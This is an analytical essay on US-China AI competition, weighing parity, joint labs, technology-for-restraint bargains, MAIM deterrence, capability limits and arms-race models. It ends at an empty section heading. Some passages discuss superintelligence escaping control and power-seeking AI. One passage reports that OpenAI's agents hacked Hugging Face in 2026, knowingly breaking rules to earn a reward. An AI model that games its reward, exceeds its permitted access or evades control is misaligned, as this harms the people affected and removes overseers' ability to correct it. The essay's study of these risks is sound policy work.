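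Parity must also last long enough to matter. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that fully automated AI research, the process behind Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, could let one country leave an equal rival far behind. If they are right about this "intelligence recursion," as they call it, parity is most fragile when it would matter most. Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, faster in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the products. If Mazarr is right, rough parity can last for years.

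### Countries that don't want to depend on a rival

For countries that are behind, the main appeal of parity is independence. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) discusses the "middle powers", roughly the G20 countries other than the United States and China. These countries depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing for computing power, model weights and access to the best systems.

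How much independence a middle power can have depends on what the two great powers want from AI. If both treat it as a weapon, they will share their best systems only with trusted partners. A middle power would then need a patron, and would have to make itself too useful to abandon and show that it can protect the technology from theft. If the great powers treat AI more like a commodity such as oil, a middle power can buy what it needs as long as it earns enough money somewhere in the AI economy. The hardest case is if the United States restricts its models and China offers slightly weaker ones on easy terms. A country that chose the cheaper Chinese models could be cut off from American ones that later became essential to its security.

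The terms of supply can change quickly, as the US government's reversals on chip exports have shown. A country that relies on foreign AI to run its hospitals or air defences has to worry about the next reversal.

To protect itself against this, a middle power needs a good enough model under its own control, though that model may be well short of parity with the frontier. It also benefits from parity between the United States and China, because two equally good suppliers would have to compete for its business. AI Frontiers cites India as a country that tries to stay on reasonable terms with China while keeping close economic ties with the United States.

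China is large enough to try to match the leader itself. AI Frontiers suggests that China may be giving away models close to the frontier to take market share from American companies and win allies, since it lacks the lead in chips and models needed to gain influence by restricting exports. According to Mazarr, most reports of official thinking in China indicate that experts there consider using AI widely as important as having the best model, and don't expect to be at a severe strategic disadvantage soon. That is encouraging for supporters of parity, because a country that expects no sudden defeat has less reason to take desperate measures. But a country that is behind and wants parity may no longer be satisfied with it after catching up, and may want a lead.

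### A joint laboratory

One way to reach parity is to share the best model. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing to disarmament because countries that agree to give up frontier AI lose the medical research and economic growth it would have produced. Countries that agree to build fewer missiles, by contrast, can spend the money on housing or hospitals. Sharing a model avoids the loss, and because a model is computer code, the leader can give its rival a copy and keep its own.

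A promise to share would not be enough, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two countries jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. It would merge a leading company from each side, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. In their earlier article, they suggest that it have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and that the two governments share control and the tax revenue from its profits equally. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running AI models roughly equally, since a country that could run far fewer copies than its rival would be much weaker even with an equally good model.

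This plan would need less monitoring than a ban on AI development. Each country would only have to know that nobody had a better model than the joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib think countries could check this because the most powerful systems will probably need industrial facilities too large to hide. They also expect the joint laboratory to be more careful than two competing ones, since neither country would fear falling behind by being cautious.

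However, the laboratory would have to stay ahead of every other developer in both countries, including American companies such as Google and Anthropic. Either the governments would have to hold the other developers back, or the laboratory would have to race them. Each government would also have a copy of the world's best model, which would be an excellent starting point for a secret project to build a better one.

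Dividing the computing power would be harder still. With an American advantage of five to 16 times, China has 6% to 17% of the two countries' combined total, and an equal division would raise its share to 50%. The United States would have to give up its largest existing advantage, in addition to the "shot at ruling the world" that Goldstein and Salib describe as the only sacrifice needed for peace on AI. Washington is unlikely to do this while it uses export controls to protect that advantage.

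### Technology in exchange for restraint

A more modest bargain would let the leader stay ahead. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology and the follower gives up the most dangerous kind. They take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help and checks that countries keep their promise.

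Stafford and Trager model the contest mathematically as two states accumulating discoveries about AI. Each discovery has economic value and some chance of leading to transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits in every period and the loser suffers a loss. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

Under the bargain, the follower stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so both advance and the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both stop cooperating for good, and the race normally resumes. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets new technology without paying for the research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

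Whether the leader and the follower agree to the bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning, and the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the follower prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is confident enough of winning that it prefers not to share. When the harm from losing only equals the benefit of winning, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

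In other versions of the model, where ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. This supports the hope that a wide lead will discourage competitors, but the condition probably doesn't hold for AI, because even discoveries well short of transformative AI are valuable. Chinese companies kept competing when they were years behind.

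Stafford and Trager also find cases in which sharing technology works but paying the follower to stay out of the race doesn't. When the leader only pays, the gap grows until the follower can no longer threaten to race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The follower expects this and rejects the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal.

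The bargain preserves the gap, so it does not create parity. But it suggests that a leader who wants a deal should avoid getting too far ahead, which is a problem for anyone who favours the largest possible lead. The follower that is one discovery behind refuses the bargain because it would have to accept second place permanently. This does not contradict Goldstein and Salib, who propose that both countries receive transformative AI together, which a near equal has much more reason to accept.

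The nuclear precedent is mixed. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, and that countries without the weapons would not accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty until they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. But the paper also cites evidence that countries receiving help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

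Separating safe from dangerous technology would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. Inspectors can check whether a country is enriching uranium far beyond what a power station needs. But a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws is also useful to an attacker, and the leader may struggle to find anything that is valuable to the follower without helping it in the race. China is also unlikely to accept permanent second place, since it has declared that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Middle powers with little chance of reaching the frontier alone are more likely to agree.

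### Parity of vulnerability

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that does not require rivals to have equally capable AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a model's training, launch a cyberattack on a data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it.

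Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already do this. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

A country could therefore have far less computing power than its rival and still stop that rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The two would be equally vulnerable even though their AI systems were unequal. The proposal doesn't ask the leader to give up its lead in capability. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay by the same three authors, describes MAIM as partly a way "to maintain strategic advantage". So a government that rejects equal capability would find MAIM easier to accept than a joint laboratory.

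MAIM relies on a threat to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on ways to check each other's data centres, and start with mild measures that can escalate if a rival continues.

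Critics question whether the threat is believable. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A threat of nuclear war over a computer project would be hard to believe unless the danger were obvious and immediate. Hendrycks and Khoja's case relies heavily on cyberattacks, covert sabotage and supply chains, which give a state options well short of bombing. Those options could plausibly delay a project, but stopping a determined superpower for good would be harder.

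It is also hard to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals may not see each other's progress clearly enough for MAIM to work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that MAIM assumes there is a level of progress that states can detect and stop before it leads to systems smarter than humans. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the point at which sabotage is justified. David Abecassis, a critic they answer, warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks, but they say most projections give it months to years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line, since nobody has destroyed the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

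This comparison is only partly convincing. A country notices when its power grid goes down, but when it watches a foreign laboratory, it may see only a large data centre using a lot of electricity, which looks much the same whether humans or AI systems are directing the research. Human researchers may also hand over their work gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a recursion begins. Inspections could help, but they would need the rival's cooperation.

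Even a believable threat might not deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues, in an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. A state that wants superintelligence badly enough may therefore decide to try and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that repeated sabotage would slow such a state down, force it to spend money on protection and push it towards less dangerous methods. They also expect that few states would continue if they foresaw such a strong response. MAIM might therefore slow a determined state, but it is unclear whether it could stop one.

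Better protection for AI projects could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a major escalation. But laboratories also need strong security to stop criminals and foreign spies from stealing their model weights. Much of that security would keep saboteurs out too, so a country would find it hard to leave its projects exposed to a rival while protecting them from everyone else.

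Finally, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and might start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed rules for responding would reduce it. They are right that a frightened state might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, but a standing threat gives each side a reason to prepare for attack and to suspect that ordinary accidents, such as a failed training run or a fire at a data centre, are sabotage. MAIM would probably be safer than a race without communication, and more dangerous than an agreement that both sides could verify.

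### Staying level without threatening attack

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would stay about level in AI while making itself harder to attack. The United States and China would promise not to strike each other's AI projects and would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on AI progress elsewhere and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. It would also protect its infrastructure, spread out its data centres and prepare to keep working after an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that resilience can deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

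This approach requires less cooperation from a rival than a joint laboratory does, and much of it is worth doing even if the rival refuses to cooperate. Resilience would also help against terrorists and AI accidents, which Mazarr expects to be more common than a sudden attempt at domination. But the approach depends on AI advancing gradually. Protected data centres would be of limited use to a country that could neither match nor survive its rival's new weapons.

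Mazarr's measures may also work against one another. He wants countries to know as much as possible about each other's AI progress, but he also recommends that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure to protect them. If China did the same, American intelligence would find it harder to tell whether the two countries were still level. A country could reduce this problem by reinforcing its data centres and building backups without concealing them.

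## The case for limiting capability instead of managing the gap

Supporters of a lead and supporters of parity both set goals for the gap between a country's AI capability and its rival's. A third group thinks the gap is the wrong target. It argues that the danger comes from how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve, so governments should limit both, regardless of which country is ahead.

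### Equal rivals at a low level and at a dangerous one

Two countries can stay equal in AI capability while their systems become capable of causing a catastrophe. Suppose both have systems that can draft reports and write simple software. When these systems fail, people notice and repair the damage. Some years later the countries are still equal, but each now has systems that can design new viruses, shut down a national power grid and do AI research faster than anyone can check it.

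Equal capability does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, as a hypothetical example with two countries shows. If each country's systems have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.2%. If each has a 10% chance, the total is 19%. If only the leader had reached the dangerous level, the total would be about 10%, so a follower that catches up nearly doubles it. A wider lead doesn't help either, because the leader's systems still carry the 10% risk.

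Speed matters because people need time to find a system's flaws and build defences. If the two countries take ten years to reach the dangerous level, they can study each generation of systems before building the next. One year is too short for that, whether they arrive together or a few months apart.

The gap could still affect the danger indirectly, because a government with a large lead may find it easier to slow down, and one that is behind may speed up out of fear. But if the gap matters only because it changes capability and pace, a government would do better to target those directly.

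### Why a race for superintelligence could defeat its purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence for the sake of argument, and concludes that they make racing extremely dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would have to come from a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

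The earliest danger is war. If the United States has a large lead and its project is about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, a Chinese government that cares about survival has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the same motive. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but rivals could probably detect the data centres, electricity use and supply chains. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time for safety.

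Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and Mazarr's doubts about striking a nuclear power apply here too. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side's systems are visibly improving themselves very quickly. They also describe how a race could lead to war even if neither side planned to stop superintelligence. Armed forces might hand more decisions to AI, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, both sides might expect to win a war. Since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a race would add to the tension over the island. These routes to war are more plausible than a deliberate strike, because none of them requires a government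 to believe in superintelligence.

Even if the leader avoids war, it may lose control of what it builds. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that made it. Katzke and Futerman add that the sudden jump needed for a decisive advantage would leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control, and that a race would tempt each side to move resources from safety to capability. Rendall and colleagues don't claim that disaster is certain, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that today's systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward. The incident shows that the control problem is real, but it doesn't show how hard the problem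 would be with far more capable systems.

The last danger is that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower the rest of their own country as well as its enemies. In the United States, control might rest with one company, one project leader or a few security officials, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because the winner has to build the system quickly and in secret, without public debate. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the United States to win in order to protect democracy. The danger is a weaker reason for restraint in China, where a ruler who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power.

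### Why mutual restraint might hold

In the earlier example of two equal states, each did better by racing, whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman think the three dangers change this, because a state that races alone still risks war, loss of control and a coup. They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

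With these payoffs, a state needs only modest confidence that its rival will hold back. If the chance of that is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 50%. Katzke and Futerman chose the payoffs to illustrate their argument, so they aren't evidence that real governments see the choice this way.

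Another of their examples shows how a state could race while fearing disaster. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it races. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would change its decision, even if some risk of cheating remained.

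### When self-interest leads to a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when states would hold back from racing. In the model, two states each choose once, either to race or to pause to make their systems as safe as possible. Racing against a pausing rival improves a state's chance of winning. But if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control and ruins both countries, a risk that is absent if a pausing state wins.

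Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version, the winner takes everything, so losing safely is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, and much depends on the size of *C*. If *C* is 2, the drop from losing safely to catastrophe is twice as large as the drop from winning safely to losing safely.

In the main example, two states are equal and there is little uncertainty in the contest. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). If *C* is 0, this is about 0.70, and the state races. Once *C* reaches about 1.6, the payoff from racing is no more than 0.5, and a mutual pause becomes stable. The formulas in the appendix give the following values of *C* for equal and unequal rivals.

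| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Only the follower races | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (parity) | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 95% | never | below 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |

So the gap still matters, even for a policy meant to apply regardless of its size. A mutual pause is possible at a lower *C* when the rivals are level than when one is far behind, because a distant follower has more to gain from a gamble. But level rivals need to trust each other over a much wider range of *C*, since neither wants to pause alone, whereas a leader with a 95% chance of winning pauses whatever the follower does.

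Restraint is easier when there is less to gain from winning. If the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the threshold at parity falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. A more uncertain contest also lowers the threshold.

The model conflicts with Katzke and Futerman's assumption that a state concerned only with survival considers domination by a rival as bad as human extinction. In the model, this assumption makes *C* equal to 0, and two equal states race. Such a state would hold back only if the chance that its victory turns out ruinous rose from 15% to about 39%, assuming racing gave the same advantage in speed. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore depends heavily on the dangers of war and a takeover at home, which Roussel and colleagues leave out.

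The pause in the model is also temporary, and one state still wins in the end, only more safely. The model assumes that pausing removes all the risk, so a pause would be worth less if safety research failed. The model ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence, though the loser might carry on and build its own. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder.

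They argue that *C*, as governments see it, is rising. Their evidence includes expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British AI safety summit in 2023, and President Biden's order that year requiring developers to share safety test results. But Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that President Trump cancelled that order soon after taking office. Public concern may be growing, but it hasn't moved American policy steadily towards restraint.

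### No finish line

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies if superintelligence would bring a sudden, decisive advantage. Arbel and Tokson think that AI competition is more likely to continue indefinitely. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but a country that builds the best AI system this year has to build a better one next year to stay ahead, and its rivals learn from what it does. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the only way to win permanently would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. If that is what officials mean by winning, they should tell the public.

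A system that could improve itself might give the leader a lasting advantage. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow self-improvement, so rivals would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. How well this argument holds depends on how capability grows. If it rises by 10 points a month, a follower six months behind the leader is always 60 points behind. If it doubles every month, the same follower has only one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability. Even a gap that large would not end the race by itself, but it might allow the leader to stop its rivals from continuing.

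The economist Jason Furman also thinks the race has no end. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares AI to cars whose top speed keeps rising. Most drivers gain nothing when the top speed goes from 100 to 500 miles an hour, and most of the economy may likewise manage without the best model. But he makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where second best may not be good enough. This exception is an important limit on the argument, because a country can have good reason to want the best hacking and defensive systems even if nobody ever wins the race.

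### Adoption and resilience as aims

If being first brings little lasting benefit, a country may gain more by using AI well. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to human-level AI with a marathon of spreading AI through the economy, and recommends that the United States prepare for the marathon. RAND calls this domestic adoption "diffusion".

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that transformative AI might take ten years or more to affect national power, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. A small team can quickly reorganise its work around AI agents, but an army or a whole economy can't. If so, a lead of a few months in 2028 would matter much less than Anthropic's timetable suggests.

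In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Choyleva writes that China already puts more weight on adoption. She cites estimates that a benchmark test costs $0.03 to run on DeepSeek's V4-Flash and $3.16 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Businesses can afford to put such a cheap model into factories, delivery systems and a robot that vaccinates pigs. But Choyleva thinks frontier progress and adoption reinforce each other, and China is pursuing both. Adoption gives a country a reason not to stake everything on being first, but it doesn't by itself limit what anyone builds.

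Wider use also means more accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should compete on net benefit, which is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Adding fast and unpredictable AI agents to such systems will probably cause more accidents. Only one in five companies already using AI told the consulting firm Deloitte that they had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

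A late adopter could therefore overtake an early one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each of two countries a gross benefit of 100 a year. The leader starts now but loses 40 a year to accidents. The follower starts two years later and loses only 10. After six years each has gained 360 in total, and from then on the follower is ahead. Resilience is thus a competitive advantage, so it is easier to promote to a government that dislikes safety rules. But resilience works best against accidents from which a country can recover, and a country might not recover if a superintelligence escaped control.

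### What a limit would require and cost

Any agreed limit needs verification, which is easier if the limit is narrow. Katzke and Futerman think governments could not control AI in general, because civilian and military systems look alike and both are spreading through the economy. They would restrict only projects to build superintelligence, which they expect to need the largest data centres and to be distinguishable from ordinary AI work. That distinction may be hard to draw, since the same companies use the same data centres to improve commercial models and to pursue superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, but they are more hopeful about cooperation on safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear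 weapons, because both countries were safer if the Soviet Union kept control of its arsenal. A country that learns how to control superintelligence would have the same reason to share its methods.

Critics also warn that a capability limit would benefit states that did not adopt it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, says that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It points to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a superintelligence plan that includes more than $53 billion in investments.

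ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they depend on following American ones. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown would put China ahead. It works less well for a long halt, because Chinese companies also do their own research and would eventually overtake American companies that had stopped. ChinaTalk also considers making American companies wait longer before releasing new models. That would give Chinese developers less to learn from, but wouldn't limit how capable the American companies' unreleased models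 become.

A limit would also delay new medicines and economic growth. Suppose advanced AI would bring benefits worth 100 units a year for the next 50 years, or 5,000 in total. A five-year delay would lose 500. A 15% risk of losing everything is an average loss of 750, so the delay is worthwhile if it removes more than two-thirds of that risk. It wouldn't remove that much if researchers learned little in those five years. Some people would also die waiting for treatments, which an average doesn't show. A narrow limit reduces these losses because hospitals and businesses can keep finding uses for the systems they already have.

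### Combining a limit with a lead or with parity

A country can limit its most dangerous projects and still try to stay ahead in technology generally. Katzke and Futerman criticise the race to superintelligence, but not the long-standing American policy of keeping a broad technological advantage. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, who has called for companies to pace development, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian rivals, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. But Qian notes that the usual ways of widening the gap include advancing American AI, even by having AI improve itself. A government that did this would speed up the most dangerous kind of progress so that it could slow it down later. Export controls and better security avoid that contradiction, though Beijing might still see them as hostile.

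A common limit on capability fits better with parity than managing the gap does, because the follower can catch up without advancing the frontier. The limit would have to be low enough for two countries to reach it safely. They could still compete below it to use AI better and to recover faster from accidents.

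## Whether matching a rival produces a spiral or a stable balance

Without an agreed limit, two countries can stay equal only by responding to each other. If one builds a bigger data centre, the other has to follow, and the first may then build again. These responses may shrink until neither side needs to add anything, or they may keep growing and lead to an arms race even though both governments only wanted to stay level.

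Past rivalries seem to support opposite conclusions about arms races. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race had made the First World War inevitable, and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, the 1930s then appeared to prove Grey wrong, because Britain, France and the United States failed to outbuild Germany, Italy and Japan, and another war followed.

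### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. If *x* and *y* are the stocks of arms of two countries, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two stocks grow. Each country builds faster when its rival has more arms (the reaction, *k* or *l*) and slower when its own arms cost more (the burden, *a* or *b*). The grievance, *g* or *h*, is hostility that leads a country to arm regardless of how many arms its rival has. The stocks settle at a stable level if the burdens outweigh the reactions (*ab* is greater than *kl*), and grow without limit if *kl* is greater.

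Suppose two identical countries each have a burden of 1 and a grievance of 1. With a reaction of 0.9, each country's stock of arms, *x*, grows at a rate of 0.9*x* − *x* + 1, or 1 − 0.1*x*, which falls to zero when *x* reaches 10. With a reaction of 1.1, the rate is 1 + 0.1*x*, so the stock keeps growing however large it becomes. The table shows each country's stock if both start with no arms.

| Years | Reaction 0.9 | Reaction 1.1 |
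|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

After one year the two cases differ by about 10%, which an intelligence agency could easily miss, so a government may be in a spiral for years before the figures show it.

Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that a third country can also upset a stable pair. If the reaction is 0.6 and the burden is 1, two countries' stocks settle at 2.5 each. If a third country joins and each reacts to both of the others, the combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds the burden, so all three stocks grow without limit. The United States and China might therefore reach a balance that would break down if a third serious competitor joined.

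Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They show where automatic matching leads, and governments can notice this and change course.

### How two sides that want only parity can race

A country that wants exactly what its rival has builds in proportion to the gap, *y* − *x*. In Richardson's terms, its reaction equals its burden and it has no grievance. If both countries do this, *kl* equals *ab*, which is the boundary between a race that settles and one that runs away. If they also adjust equally fast, matching closes the gap without increasing the total, so stocks of 10 and 6 meet at 8. If the leader refuses to give anything up, they meet at 10.

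Because exact matching is on the boundary between a stable balance and a spiral, a small error is enough to start a spiral. Suppose two countries have 100 units each and want only parity, but each overestimates the other by 10%. Each sees 110 and builds to 110, then sees 121 and builds to 121. Stocks grow by 10% a round and reach 259 after ten rounds. The two countries are equal throughout, but each always believes it is behind. To an outsider, they look like two countries that each want a 10% lead. Each country is likely to see its rival that way too, and may conclude that it needs a larger margin.

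The same arithmetic shows whether two different goals are compatible. If the product of the ratios that the two sides want is above 1, they can't both be satisfied and the stocks will grow. From 1909 the British Admiralty wanted 60% more modern battleships than Germany, while Admiral Tirpitz, who directed the German build-up, wanted two-thirds of Britain's strength, so the product was 1.6 times 0.67, or 1.07. In 1913 Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 to 10 in Britain's favour, which lowered his goal to 0.625 of Britain's strength and the product to 1. Germany was by then putting more of its money into the army, and the naval race had eased.

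If one country wants a lead and its rival wants parity, the product is always above 1. For example, if the United States wants to be 20% ahead and China wants to be level, the product is 1.2 even if both measure the gap perfectly. If both want parity, their goals are compatible and they need only measure the gap accurately. That is still difficult in AI, where published estimates of the gap in 2026 differed by several months.

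Overestimates and underestimates do not necessarily cancel out. Governments rarely scrap what they have built, so an overestimate adds to the stock while an underestimate only delays the next increase. If each side is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate by 10%, and never cuts, each stock grows by an average of 5% in the first round. Officials also have reason to err on the high side, since the public is more likely to forgive them for overspending than for being taken by surprise.

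### When the responses get smaller

How strongly a country reacts to a rival's buildup depends on what it needs to feel safe again. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks how much a country must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, defence has the advantage. Suppose it is 50 cents. When one side adds $100 million, the other restores its safety with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and so on, until the increases die out at a combined total of $200 million. If offsetting each dollar cost $1.10, every response would be larger than the one before.

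Arnold Wolfers, an earlier scholar of international politics, suggested that a state content with rough equality might persuade its rival to accept it too, by showing that it wanted only to protect itself. Jervis points out that this assumes defence has the advantage. If attacking is easier, a rival that accepts parity may still gain by striking first, so its acceptance is little evidence that it wants only to protect itself.

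It also matters whether a country can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. A neighbour has no need to respond to a line of forts, because forts can't invade anybody, but it does have reason to respond to mobile artillery that can destroy forts. Together the two conditions give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: arms races are likely and each side has reason to strike first | States threaten each other somewhat, but both can be fairly safe |
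| **They can be told apart** | States can arm defensively without alarming others, but aggression may succeed | Safest: states can protect themselves without provoking a response |

Jervis places most of history in the top right. Europe before 1914 was close to the top left, but only because its leaders misunderstood their own weapons. They expected quick victories, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they could have had the safest situation of the four, and nobody would have gained by mobilising first.

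Whether AI favors attackers or defenders varies by use. Once a company has fixed a software flaw, an attacker can't use it again, so a model that finds flaws may help defenders more if they get it first. But an attacker with a new virus needs to succeed only once, while defenders may need months to produce a vaccine.

On the other condition, AI belongs mostly in the top row. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so closely integrated that they often do the same things. They want leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through watermarks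 or separate hardware.

That would help, but a recognisably military system could still be meant for either attack or defence. By Jervis's reasoning, if a country can't tell which, it is likely to match the system just in case.

Jervis argues that states can wait to see what a rival does if they can survive being behind for a while. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead briefly, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. If Mazarr's proposal to make the United States more resilient worked, the country would have less need to match China so closely.

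Officials can also overlook restraint. In a 1903 memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, a British officer compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but never considered that neither might build. He recommended building because Russia might otherwise gain an advantage.

### Naval ratios between the wars

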